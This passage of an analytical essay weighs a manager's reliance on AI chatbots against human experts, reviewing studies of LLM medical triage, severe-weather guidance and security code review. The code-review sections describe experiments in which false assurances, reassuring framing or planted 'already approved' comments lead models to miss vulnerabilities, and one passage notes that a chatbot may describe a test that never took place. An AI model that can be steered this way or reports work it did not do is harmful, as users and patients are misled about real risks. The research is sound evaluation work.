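The manager could try the participants' task herself by writing down, step by step, what happens between a clinic employee clicking "download" and the patient list arriving. She would probably begin with the login. She would then have to explain how the server determines *which* clinic's list the employee may have, and would find that she has no idea. The researcher says this is the step the system is missing. She knows what a login is for, but that is easy to confuse with knowing how the parts produce the result. *Subjective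 Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses this confusion as a source of overconfidence.

Finding the gap would make the manager less sure, but it wouldn't teach her more about the server. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. Shallow understanding isn't limited to managers, either. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, notes recent views that scientists may not be so different from laypeople. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, argues that people get by with skeletal frameworks and an ability to judge and rely on what others know. The exercise is useful to the manager if it leads her to consult someone who can fill the gap.

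Nguyen also recommends growing suspicious of ideas that are too easy to accept, much as people have learned to be wary of snacks that taste a little too good. Applied strictly, this would penalise good explanations, since they are also clear. Such suspicion works better as a prompt to ask what supports an answer than as a reason to disbelieve it.

### The argument for relying on the model

Hardwig's reasoning can also support the chatbot. If a layperson should defer to whoever is in a better position to know, and a model is in a better position than any human she can reach, then ignoring the model is the same mistake as ignoring the doctor. The argument needs four premises:

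1. The model is more accurate than any expert within reach on this class of question.
2. This question belongs to that class.
3. The user has supplied the facts that matter.
4. The wording has not bent the answer.

Anyone who accepts all four should give the model's answer at least as much weight as the expert's.

The premise about accuracy is easier to satisfy than it may sound, because the only "expert" available may be the developer who wrote the page, or there may be no expert at all. Experts also make systematic mistakes. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that they are vulnerable to much the same biases as novices, and that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments. If he is right, a model does not have to be very good to match an expert who is guessing. His argument is weaker against an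 expert who tests the page directly, for example by logging in with two accounts.

Overall accuracy can also mislead when serious flaws are rare. If 50 of 1,000 reports are about serious flaws, a sticker that reads "safe" on every system is right 95 percent of the time but misses every flaw. An expert who catches 45 of the flaws and raises false alarms about 100 harmless reports is right only 89.5 percent of the time. The manager needs a model that misses a smaller share of serious flaws than the expert does, without raising too many false alarms.

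The manager's question is probably of a different kind. A model may have earned some trust on general questions such as "Is it serious if one customer can read another's files?", but she needs to know whether her own server allows it. The two questions look much the same to her because telling them apart takes some of the expertise she lacks. A good human expert helps by recognising the limits of their field, as when a family doctor refers a patient to a cardiologist, whereas a model that has learned to guess is more likely to answer anyway.

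The manager hasn't supplied the facts that matter either, and she may not know what they are. Goldman describes sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby calls out the make and color of each passing car. It is reasonable to believe him until one looks and sees that he is blindfolded. An expert without access to the server is in the blindfolded man's position, but would probably ask for access. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, cite earlier findings that models rarely ask clarifying questions and tend to fill in missing details. Their study covers personal questions, such as whether to leave a job, and excludes factual ones. They distinguish asking a model to decide from asking it for considerations that the user can weigh. If the manager asked the model which facts would change its verdict, she could take the list to her developer.

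She can partly test for slanted wording by asking again without the deadline and the word "really", or by asking as if she were the researcher. If the verdict changes, the wording had some influence on it. If it doesn't, she has ruled out only the slants she thought of. This premise can also fail for human advisers, because consultants hear about Thursday's release too and some of them will want to please the client.

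All four premises can be true at once. Suppose a supplier publishes a warning that lists the affected versions of a software library. The manager looks up her version number, pastes the entire warning into a model and asks neutrally whether that version is on the list. The text contains everything relevant, and it would be reasonable to trust a model with a good record on such lookups over a tired developer. An agent that ran the two-account test would make her original question much more like this one, because the server's response doesn't depend on how she phrased the request.

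Even when the premises hold, the manager may still need the expert. Suppose the model misses 10 percent of serious flaws and the expert misses 30 percent. As before, the prior is 5 percent and the model rates 95 percent of sound systems as safe. After a "safe" rating, the remaining risk is about 0.55 percent, for an expected loss of about $55,000. If the expert's misses are independent of the model's, the expert's review would catch 70 percent of the flaws the model missed, saving about $39,000 on average for a fee of $20,000. If the manager can afford only one adviser, she should choose the model, but she does better with both. The review stops paying for itself once the expert catches fewer than about 36 percent of the flaws that the model misses.

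### What accountability adds

People often argue that a human adviser is preferable because an expert who signs a report can be questioned about it now and sued over it later. That might be a reason to believe the report, or it might only determine who is blamed if the report is wrong.

Liability can make an expert's advice more reliable by affecting what she does before she signs. Suppose a consultant earns $20,000 for declaring the page safe but would have to pay $1 million if the page led to a breach. She would lose money on average by signing if she put the chance of a breach above 2 percent. If she reasons this way, the manager can infer from her signature that she puts the chance at 2 percent or less. She also has a reason to run the two-account test before signing. In Goldman's terms, she has an interest in the outcome, but one that favours accuracy. A chatbot has no money at risk,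 so the manager cannot draw the same inference when it declares the page safe.

How much a client can infer from a consultant's signature depends on the penalty she faces for being wrong. If the contract limits damages to a refund of the fee, she is no worse off for signing, whatever she believes. If she pays for missed flaws but not for false alarms, she has a reason to call nearly everything dangerous, which makes her assurances of safety more informative and her warnings less so.

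Questioning the expert also helps, within limits. Hardwig thinks a layperson's questions will expose only the more obvious quacks, and that only someone with the expert's training can judge whether a layperson's objection is a good one. But the manager needs no training to ask which accounts the consultant used, which page she requested and what came back. A chatbot will answer these questions too, and more patiently, but it may describe a test that never took place. A consultant can also lie about a test, but she would be committing fraud and leaving evidence of it. With either adviser, the manager is better off asking for the server's log than for an account of what happened, because an unsigned log of the right test is stronger evidence that the page is safe than a signed letter that mentions no test.

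A signature also has benefits unrelated to whether the page is safe. It may protect the manager in front of her board, and it spreads the burden of the decision, a service that Cheng and colleagues say oracles have long provided. It may also bring compensation. If the consultant's insurer would cover $4 million of a $10 million loss, the manager's expected loss at the original 2.2 percent risk falls from about $217,000 to $130,000. The probability of a breach stays at 2.2 percent, so the patients are no safer.

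The company behind a chatbot might also be liable for a wrong answer, depending on the law and its terms of service. That risk could push the company to lower the chatbot's miss rate for all users, but it would not lead anyone to inspect this server before the manager closes the report.

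## Tests of models on health and weather dangers

Researchers can come closer to measuring a miss rate in medicine than in the manager's case. They write descriptions of patients, have doctors decide how urgently each patient needs care, and count how often a model recommends less urgent care than the doctors did, an error doctors call under-triage. This error is often milder than a false "safe", because the model may still tell the patient to see a doctor, but too late.

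### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results and vital signs. They gave the chatbot 16 variants of each version, varying the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether the text mentioned an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of transport, and whether it included somebody's opinion of how serious the symptoms were. For each of the 960 queries, the chatbot had to choose one of four recommendations: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or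 go to the emergency department now.

To set the reference answers, one researcher collected clinical guidelines for every scenario, and three doctors on the team independently chose the right level. Their agreement was 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They settled on a single level for half of the vignettes and accepted two neighbouring levels for the other half, which were borderline cases.

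ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52 percent), each time advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. But the 64 responses come from only four vignettes about two conditions: an asthma attack that four uses of an inhaler had not relieved, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a supplementary test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, the chatbot made no such error in 128 responses. Including those responses would lower the rate to 17 percent. The miss rate for emergencies in general depends on the mix of emergencies that people bring to the chatbot, so neither figure measures it.

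The chatbot's explanations are more informative than the percentage. In the asthma case, its explanation identified slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, then discounted it because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". All five misses on ketoacidosis occurred when the vignette included lab results, and one response described the normal ones as reassuring. Normal results also affected whether a crisis-line banner appeared. When a 27-year-old reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses to the version without lab results and in none of the 16 responses to the version with normal results, although normal blood tests do not make suicide less likely.

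Other people's opinions affected recommendations in the borderline cases, much as reassuring context does in code review, but the study found no significant effect in the clear cases. In the borderline cases, the recommendation shifted to a different level in 32 of 240 responses with a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and in 8 of 240 without one. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6. The raw counts give a ratio of only about 4.5; the larger figure comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes. The abstract describes relatives and friends playing symptoms down, but the remarks also included false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 shifts, counting those with and without a remark, were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range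 the doctors accepted.

The chatbot also raised many mild false alarms. In 65 percent of responses about patients who could have stayed at home, it recommended seeing a doctor, though never going to the emergency department.

### How the answer format changes the result

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". OpenAI also said, according to Medical Economics, that it had built the product to ask follow-up questions and that only a limited number of people had access to it. The test prompt told the chatbot to choose a level even if it would normally ask for more information. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect worse results in real use, because patients leave out symptoms and misapply good advice.

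Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested part of this objection. They gave one variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied the wording, using either the original text or a rewrite in a patient's voice with the same facts, and had the models answer either with a letter from A to D or in prose. These are the under-triage rates on the four emergency vignettes:

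| | Letter | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's wording | 21% | 50% |

Every miss behind the 50 percent figure, which appears to replicate the original result, was advice that the scorers placed at "24 to 48 hours". For ketoacidosis without lab results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or a check was impossible. Two of the six tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also scored the prose answers and were instructed to count the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it. Whether such an answer is a miss depends on whether the patient does the check, which a test that ends after one message cannot show.

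Free-text answers can also score better than multiple-choice ones. In a separate experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on their own asthma case. The model chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Because each format produces a new response, the researchers cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the scorers read it.

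But the format does not explain all of ChatGPT Health's misses. On the asthma vignette with measurements, the six other models chose the emergency department in 12 of 12 runs of the original prompt, while ChatGPT Health under-triaged 13 of 16 variants. That points to a weakness in the product, which ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini. The version without measurements is harder to judge, because the six models chose the emergency department in only 4 of 12 runs, and a doctor who audited the replication did not share the original team's view that the asthma cases had to go there. When the asthma cases are excluded, ChatGPT Health missed 5 of 32, or 16 percent.

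### Studies with lower figures

*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) used ten vignettes to compare ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the English health service's urgent advice line. Both chatbots caught all five emergencies, which included a stroke and an ectopic pregnancy. The symptom checker missed one, an acute form of glaucoma, and offered a call from a nurse. Brown wrote the vignettes, set the reference answers from national guidelines and ran each vignette once per system.

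Catching five out of five emergencies is weak evidence of a low miss rate, since a model that misses 45 percent of emergencies would still catch five in a row about one time in twenty. The scoring was also generous, because Brown counted the most urgent option when a chatbot offered several. Gemini therefore got full credit for the ectopic pregnancy although it also suggested less urgent care. Under the same rule, many of the conditional answers in the replication might have counted as correct.

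Larger tests of newer models found that they sometimes under-triaged serious cases, meaning they understated the urgency. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*). Doctors scored the prose answers without knowing which model had written them. On the 50 questions that called for emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8 percent, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16 percent and Grok 4.1 22 percent. An overlapping team, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), used much the same method in a companion study of questions about depression in older people (*Large language models for late-life depression*). On its 30 high-risk questions, ChatGPT under-triaged 17 percent, Gemini 27 percent and the Chinese chatbot Doubao 37 percent. The numbers are small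 (ChatGPT's rates are 4 of 50 and 5 of 30), but a higher rate for depression would make sense because an older person's suicide risk may show only indirectly, for instance in giving away possessions.

The most careful of these tests was of a company's own product. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an assistant from the health company Verily that runs on GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers generated cases from nurses' telephone triage protocols and had a simulated patient answer the assistant's questions, which addresses part of OpenAI's objection. Panels of five doctors judged each case without seeing the assistant's advice. The most common answer became the reference, and ties went to the more urgent level.

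Verily's assistant under-triaged 28 of 406 urgent cases, or 6.9 percent. It failed the test because the team had required in advance that the whole confidence interval fall below 5 percent, and the interval was 4.6 to 9.8 percent. The assistant missed only 3 of the 312 cases that all the doctors had called urgent, but 25 of the other 94, or 27 percent. The overall miss rate therefore depends heavily on how many disputed cases a team includes. Verily's top category also covered urgent care outside an emergency department, so an answer that passed this test could have failed the ChatGPT Health test.

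Over half of Verily's test cases were urgent, and 7.5 percent of the patients whom the assistant did not send for immediate care needed it. If the error rates were the same in a population where 5 percent of cases were urgent, the formula for residual risk would give about 0.4 percent.

In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies with real patients and reported under-triage rates from 2 to 17.2 percent. Only four studies qualified, and all tested tools that follow fixed rules or decision trees. The reviewers found no eligible study of a language model, so these rates do not measure how chatbots perform.

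The two ends of the range also measure different things. The 2 percent comes from a Canadian study that counted only missed urgent cases with potential for harm, while the 17.2 percent comes from a Finnish study that counted every recommendation less urgent than a nurse's. The Finnish study's definition of safety allowed small disagreements, and 97.6 percent of the same tool's recommendations met it. Both studies divided by all patients, including those with nothing urgent, so neither figure is the share of urgent cases that were missed. Verily's 28 urgent misses would come to 3.6 percent if divided by all patients.

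### A model that cannot see the warning

In the triage tests, the model was given the vignette, but *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) examined what happens when the decisive fact is missing, which is closer to the manager's situation. While trying out a weather assistant in Tucson, Arizona, during a flash flood warning, Fadurudeen noticed that a version without access to official alerts said there were none, although the National Weather Service had issued two.

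To find out how common this was, Fadurudeen recorded real alerts and weather conditions in October 2026 and replayed them to one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. There were 69 cases with an active alert, 32 from US locations without one, and 16 from places outside the service's coverage. The setups varied the model's instructions and whether it received the alerts. A response counted as false reassurance if it denied there was an alert or a hazard while an alert was active, and as a false alarm if it rated the severity above "none" when there was no alert.

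| Setup | False reassurance | Any false alarm | False alarm rated moderate or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts, the product's full prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Alerts, neutral prompt | 0% | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| No alerts, neutral prompt | 37.7% | 96.9% | 46.9% |
| No alerts, told to disclose this | 44.9% | 100% | 46.9% |

In a fifth setup, the model received only a question about how to prepare in a given place. In all 69 alert cases, it replied with a question about what the user was preparing for, so its replies offered neither reassurance nor help.

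With the neutral prompt, supplying the alerts, with nothing else changed, reduced false reassurances from 26 to 0 in 69 cases. The 26 responses described calm conditions or said that there was no immediate threat, which is harder for a user to recognise as a claim about alerts than the flat denial from Tucson. The narrow definition of false reassurance also excludes 7 responses that played the alert down and 19 that discussed a different hazard. Counting these, three quarters of the responses failed to convey the danger.

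Telling the model to disclose that it could not see live alerts did not measurably help. The model disclosed this in 12 of 69 responses, but 31 responses (44.9 percent) still described calm conditions or no immediate threat, compared with 37.7 percent without the instruction. The increase could easily be chance (*p* = 0.40), so it is not evidence that the instruction does harm. Fadurudeen contrasts this result with an experiment on failing software tools, in which a similar instruction cut false claims of success from 22.8 to 9.3 percent. The results may differ because those agents saw a tool fail, while the weather model received no sign that anything was missing.

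The alerts did not prevent false alarms. With the neutral prompt, the model rated 28 of the 32 quiet cases above "none", although it called 27 of those minor. Adding a sentence that told it to state plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency reduced the false alarm rate from 87.5 to 31.3 percent. Removing that sentence from the product's full prompt raised the rate only from 0 to 3.1 percent, so other parts of that prompt must also have been suppressing false alarms.

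These results all come from one pipeline and one author, who built the assistant and labelled all the responses alone. Fadurudeen wrote the final labelling scheme after a first pass put the full product's false reassurance rate at 9.1 percent, and under the new scheme the rate fell to zero. Fadurudeen discloses this, and labelling is unlikely to explain the large gap between results on neutral prompts with and without alerts. The sample contained no alerts of the highest severity and almost no tornado warnings, partly because the recording computer was asleep for 77 percent of the collection period.

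Automated scoring alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about disclosure. A program that searched the responses for telltale phrases put the rate of false reassurance at 21.7 percent without the instruction and 5.8 percent with it, so the instruction appeared to work. But the program missed 53 of the 57 cases that Fadurudeen found by reading the responses.

### Whether a model is better informed than a doctor

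At a summit in September 2026, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI can offer people a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Even a perfect score on the triage tests could not have confirmed this, because doctors supplied the reference answers. If a model's answer was correct and the doctors' was not, the model's would have been marked wrong. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare the advice of models and doctors with what later happened to the patients.

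Kennedy has a point about how much information AI can draw on. America.gov, a chatbot the White House launched on the day of his speech, uses about 29,000 government websites, far more than any doctor could read. In CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the physician Céline Gounder describes sending it 37 questions. The chatbot handled the emergencies well. Its answer about chest pain with a numb left arm began "Call 9-1-1 now", and its answer about a toddler who had swallowed blood pressure pills put the number for Poison Control first. When she asked about vaccines and autism, it reported that official pages contradicted each other and quoted both versions.

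The chatbot gave the wrong answer about the hepatitis B vaccine. In December 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending the vaccine for every newborn. In March 2026, a federal judge paused that change, which restored the recommendation, and the government appealed. Gounder asked about the newborn dose in three ways, and each time the chatbot gave more weight to the December documents and left out the court order.

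Gounder gives no overall score, so her test provides examples but no error rate. It does show how an answer based on official sources can still be wrong. When she asked how the chatbot chose between conflicting pages, it replied that it preferred the agency running the programme and then the most recent official source. That rule usually works, but here the newest page was the one the court had suspended. A parent who checked the answer by rephrasing the question would have received the same wrong advice.

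## Tests of models on software security

Researchers can check a model's answers more reliably in software security than in medicine, because open-source projects that repair a security flaw usually publish the code from before and after the repair. Researchers can show a model each version separately and see whether it calls the first vulnerable and the second safe.

This function returns a clinic's patient list:

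```
def patient_list(user, clinic):
    return load_patients(clinic)
```

The repaired version compares the user's clinic with the requested one:

```
def patient_list(user, clinic):
    if user.clinic != clinic:
        return "Access denied"
    return load_patients(clinic)
```

A model produces a false negative, or miss, if it calls the first version safe, and a false positive, or false alarm, if it calls the second vulnerable.

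A model that has only a function's text predicts a verdict without running the code, often after writing out some reasoning, such as where the clinic number comes from and whether anything restricts it. It can notice that the first version lacks a comparison, but it can't tell whether another part of the program makes that comparison before calling the function. This missing context also matters in the tests. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) cites a manual inspection which found that many functions in such collections are vulnerable only because of the code that calls them.

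### How often models miss known flaws

Cichoń and Dmitruk gave seven models 1,000 pairs of flawed and repaired functions from C and C++ projects. The models received one function at a time, with no tools and no surrounding code. Each model answered three times, and the majority verdict counted. For half of the pairs, somebody had reproduced the flaw by running the program; for the rest, the labels are based only on the repair.

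The first three columns of figures below follow from the published results for four of the models. The last column comes from applying Bayes' rule to those figures, starting from the manager's 5 percent.

| Model | Flawed functions called safe | Repaired functions called vulnerable | Pairs with both verdicts right | Risk left after "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7% | 84% | 11% | 2.2% |
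| Grok 4.3 | 22% | 57% | 25% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29% | 55% | 18% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 49% | 45% | 10% | 4.4% |

GPT-5.2 has by far the lowest miss rate, but when it calls a system safe, the manager still faces a 2.2 percent risk, the same as with the invented model that missed 40 percent of flaws. This is because GPT-5.2 called only 16 percent of the repaired functions safe, while the invented model called 95 percent of sound systems safe. GPT-5.2's alarms are even less informative, since the model raises them about nearly everything, and one would raise her estimate only from 5 percent to about 5.5 percent.

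This does not show in F1, a common summary score that combines the share of flaws a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven models on these pairs, at 0.67, but labeling every function "vulnerable" would give the same score.

At least the better models do better than random guessing. When Opus 4.8 gave the two versions of a function different verdicts, it correctly identified the flawed one about nine times out of ten. But it gave both versions the same verdict in 80 percent of pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested 61 smaller open models. Of all 68 models, 37 showed no clear ability to tell the flawed version from the repaired one, and 64 gave both versions the same verdict more often than expected by chance. Most verdicts seem to depend on the code that the two versions share, although the versions differ only in the repair.

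Repaired functions are an unusually hard test of false alarms because they look almost exactly like flawed ones. A model may call more of a company's ordinary code safe, and its "safe" would then be stronger evidence than the table suggests. Some alarms about repaired functions may be correct, if the repair left another flaw. The seven models don't include the flagship models of October 2026, which may do better.

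A miss rate also depends on the test as well as the model. In their June 2026 study, Shahriar and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a neutral request to review code, and it missed 10 percent of flawed C and C++ functions, 19 percent of flawed Python snippets and 30 percent of flawed Java snippets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 27, 35 and 46 percent, respectively. The Python and Java collections contained only flawed code, so they provide no false alarm rates, and a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored perfectly on them.

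*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that models were better at separating flawed code from sound code on another function-level test, though general-purpose models raised false alarms on 15 to 46 percent of sound code. The paper argues for models built specially for security, and one of these performed best, with a false alarm rate of 9.7 percent. Its other published scores imply that it missed about 16 percent of flaws. At those rates, an answer of "safe" would lower the manager's risk from 5 percent to 0.9 percent, still more than four times her threshold for skipping the expert review. Cichoń and Dmitruk, however, tested seven security-tuned models and found that none was much better than random at telling the versions apart.

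A model can correctly call code vulnerable but misidentify the flaw, and a developer who acts on its answer may then repair the wrong line. *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared models' explanations with the actual repairs. GPT-4o-mini flagged 97 percent of the flawed files but identified the real flaw in only 31 percent. Across four models, 58 to 71 percent of the alarms about flawed files pointed to something other than the real flaw. These models are older and mostly small, so the figures are probably out of date, but most later tests still give full credit for the word "vulnerable" alone.

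### Reputation, deadlines and earlier verdicts

The manager mentioned her release date when she asked about the researcher's email. Shahriar and colleagues tested something similar. Before the request to review the code, they added a statement that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly and prevents delays from false alarms. The statement is true of software projects in general but contains no information about the function.

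Adding the sentence about delays raised GPT-5.2's miss rate on the C and C++ functions from 10 to 31 percent and lowered its false alarm rate from 86 to 67 percent. Sonnet 4.6's miss rate rose from 27 to 47 percent, and its false alarm rate fell from 63 to 49 percent. On this collection, a "safe" from GPT-5.2 after the neutral request would lower the manager's estimate from 5 to 3.6 percent. With the sentence about delays added, the same answer would lower her estimate only to 4.7 percent, so she would learn almost nothing from it.

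The researchers tried three kinds of cue on eight models, always leaving the code unchanged:

- **Author reputation.** The code came from a principal security engineer who had worked at Google's Project Zero, a well-known team that looks for flaws, or from a newly hired junior developer. In a second version, the author was a prolific or a first-time contributor.
- **Task framing.** The prompt stressed either the cost of delays or the cost of a breach. In a second version, it asked the model to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify possible violations of them.
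- **An earlier verdict.** An automated analysis had marked the code "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE", or the code had passed or failed a routine check.

Framing had the largest and most consistent effect. All eight models caught more flaws with the alarming wording than with the reassuring wording. For example, models detected more flaws when asked for violations of the guidelines than when asked whether the code complied with them. The manager's question, "Is this really a problem?", is closer to the reassuring wording.

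The other cues affected models differently. An earlier "SAFE" raised Sonnet 4.6's miss rate on the C and C++ functions by 12 points but hardly changed GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 caught slightly more flaws when the author was the security engineer. The author's reputation changed which flaws Sonnet 4.6 caught but hardly changed how many. It flagged 12 flawed functions only when the junior developer had written them and 15 only when the security engineer had.

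Detections and false alarms rose and fell together, whatever the cue. Across 48 combinations of model and cue, each additional percentage point of detection came with 0.99 additional points of false alarms on average. Shahriar and colleagues compare the cue to a volume knob because it makes a model more or less likely to flag code without making it much better at telling flawed code from sound code. Compared with the neutral prompt, none of the 18 combinations involving the three commercial models raised detection by more than it raised false alarms.

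The models' explanations support this reading. The security engineer's name led GPT-5.2 to flag nine flawed functions that it had passed both with the neutral prompt and with the junior developer's name. It identified the flaw in only two of the nine and was partly right about two more. For the other five, it gave a plausible but wrong reason.

False alarms on sound code rose almost as much as detections did. It would be reasonable for a model to check a beginner's code more closely, but closer checking should not find more flaws in sound code.

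Mitropoulos and colleagues used a blunter cue, telling the models that the code was free of particular kinds of flaw, and got a bigger effect. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate on flawed files fell from 97 to 4 percent, Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 68 to 9 percent, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 96 to 79 percent. They conclude that reassurance does much more harm than alarm, but the comparison is uneven. For repaired files, they report only the effect of alarming cues, and three of the four models already flagged more than 90 percent of those files with a neutral prompt, so their false alarms had little room to rise. Without results for repaired files under the reassuring cue, it is unclear whether the models became worse at telling flawed files from repaired ones or just flagged fewer files of both kinds.

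### False assurances from another tool

Liu and Gao published stronger evidence of an asymmetry in October 2026. In their experiment, described earlier, falsely assuring models that a safety check was present made some of them miss flaws, while falsely warning them that a check was missing did little harm.

Liu and Gao measured how far false assurances and false alarms each moved models' verdicts on code towards the note's claim, compared with true notes about the same operations. If notes only made a model more or less willing to flag code, both kinds should have pulled verdicts about equally far. On average across seven models chosen for this test, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", whereas false alarms, if anything, had the opposite of their expected effect, moving verdicts 6 points away from "vulnerable".

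This result narrows the volume-knob finding without contradicting it. The model can compare "the index is checked on line 12" with line 12, but "A junior developer wrote this" gives it nothing to check in the function. During an ordinary review, DeepSeek's chat model disputed false alarms in 80 percent of its answers but false assurances in only 28 percent. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate request only to check each claim, it rejected 79 percent of the false alarms and 76 percent of the false assurances. The model could usually tell that an assurance was false, but it often did not check the claim during an ordinary review.

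Changing the instructions was less reliable than a separate check. On the first set of functions, presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised detection under false assurances from 64 to 82 percent. On a new set, detection rose only from 38 to 45 percent, which could be chance. Printing the contradicting line of code next to a false note did not help. The manager would therefore gain only a weak safeguard by adding "please double-check" to her prompt if the chatbot has already received a scanner's clean report. She would do better to open a new chat and ask only whether the code supports a specific claim in that report.

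The models all came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, so the experiment does not directly show how OpenAI's or Anthropic's models respond to such notes. The effect also varied between samples. Alibaba's qwen-plus seemed unaffected by false assurances on the first set but lost 11 points on a later one.

### When false comments made no difference

The evidence on whether reassuring context misleads models is mixed. For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short pieces of Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one flaw, and gave them to eight models with and without misleading comments. Some comments said that a security team had already approved the code. No model's detection rate changed significantly. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 95 percent of the flaws without comments and 94 percent with them, while DeepSeek's commercial chat model went from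 89 to 93 percent. The experiment was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a drop of 10 percentage points.

The results may differ because the studies tested different kinds of flaws. Thornton's samples were mostly 15 to 60 lines long, and the commercial models caught 89 to 96 percent of the flaws in bare code. Shahriar and colleagues used functions from real projects and found that reputation and earlier verdicts affected detection less for flaws with a recognisable pattern than for flaws that require reasoning about what the program does. Comments may neither help nor mislead a model that immediately recognises a dangerous database query. The position of the reassurance may also matter. Thornton put it inside the code, where comments are often out of date, whereas the other researchers put it in the request.

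The two studies also measure different things. Thornton counted a flaw as caught if the answer contained a keyword for the right type of flaw, which is stricter than accepting any answer of "vulnerable". But all the code in the test was flawed, so it can't show whether the comments changed the rate of false alarms.

Thornton also tried adding warnings from conventional code-scanning tools. Detection rose to 96.9 percent, and the models caught 27 of the 57 flaws they had missed in code with misleading comments. This looks much better than the tiny gain Liu and Gao got from true notes. However, a warning such as "possible SQL injection" may contain the keyword that the scoring program searched for, so a model could get some of the credit by repeating the warning.

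The five commercial models missed three flaws most often. Four failed to notice that a login check leaked information through its response time. Three missed a flaw that depended on something changing between a permission check and the action it was meant to protect. Three also failed to notice that individually correct access rules in a Java program combined to let the wrong user through. These results matter to the manager because the researcher's email is also about access rules, which may be spread over many files on a real server. The two-account test would expose the problem even if nobody could find it in the code.

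### Finding flaws and certifying that none remain

AI models are now very good at finding software flaws, so it may seem odd to doubt their assessments. Shahriar and colleagues note that Opus 4.6 discovered 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, 14 of them of high severity. This is impressive because Firefox is mature software that many people have examined. A company that refused such help because models make mistakes would leave real flaws for others to find.

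The 22 successes don't show how many flaws remain, which anyone vouching for a system's security needs to know. Suppose a system has ten serious flaws and a model catches each one independently with a probability of 95 percent, which was Opus 4.6's rate on Thornton's short samples. The model will find 9.5 flaws on average, but it will miss at least one in 40 percent of such systems. That makes it excellent for finding flaws but poor for guaranteeing that none remain, because an attacker may need only one.

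False alarms do less damage when a model is searching for vulnerabilities, because a developer or an agent can test each reported flaw and discard any they can't reproduce. The model can also choose where to look and give up on code it can't understand.

A model relied on to guarantee software has to judge all of it. Suppose the manager's software consists of 50 sound functions, and she will accept it only if the model calls every one of them safe. At the specialised security model's false alarm rate of 9.7 percent, and assuming independent errors, the software would pass less than 1 percent of the time. At GPT-5.2's rate on repaired functions, it would almost never pass. Someone would have to dismiss some of the alarms, and each dismissal could overlook a real flaw. Liu and Gao cite earlier work in which coding agents removed most of the false alarms from security scanners but risked suppressing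 real vulnerabilities.

A model's skill at finding flaws still makes its assurance more valuable when it has used that skill on the system it is vouching for. If an agent has searched all the clinic company's code, tested the live pages and found no flaws, its report may be better evidence than a tired developer could provide. If a chatbot has only read one email, the same model's work on Firefox doesn't make its assurance more valuable.

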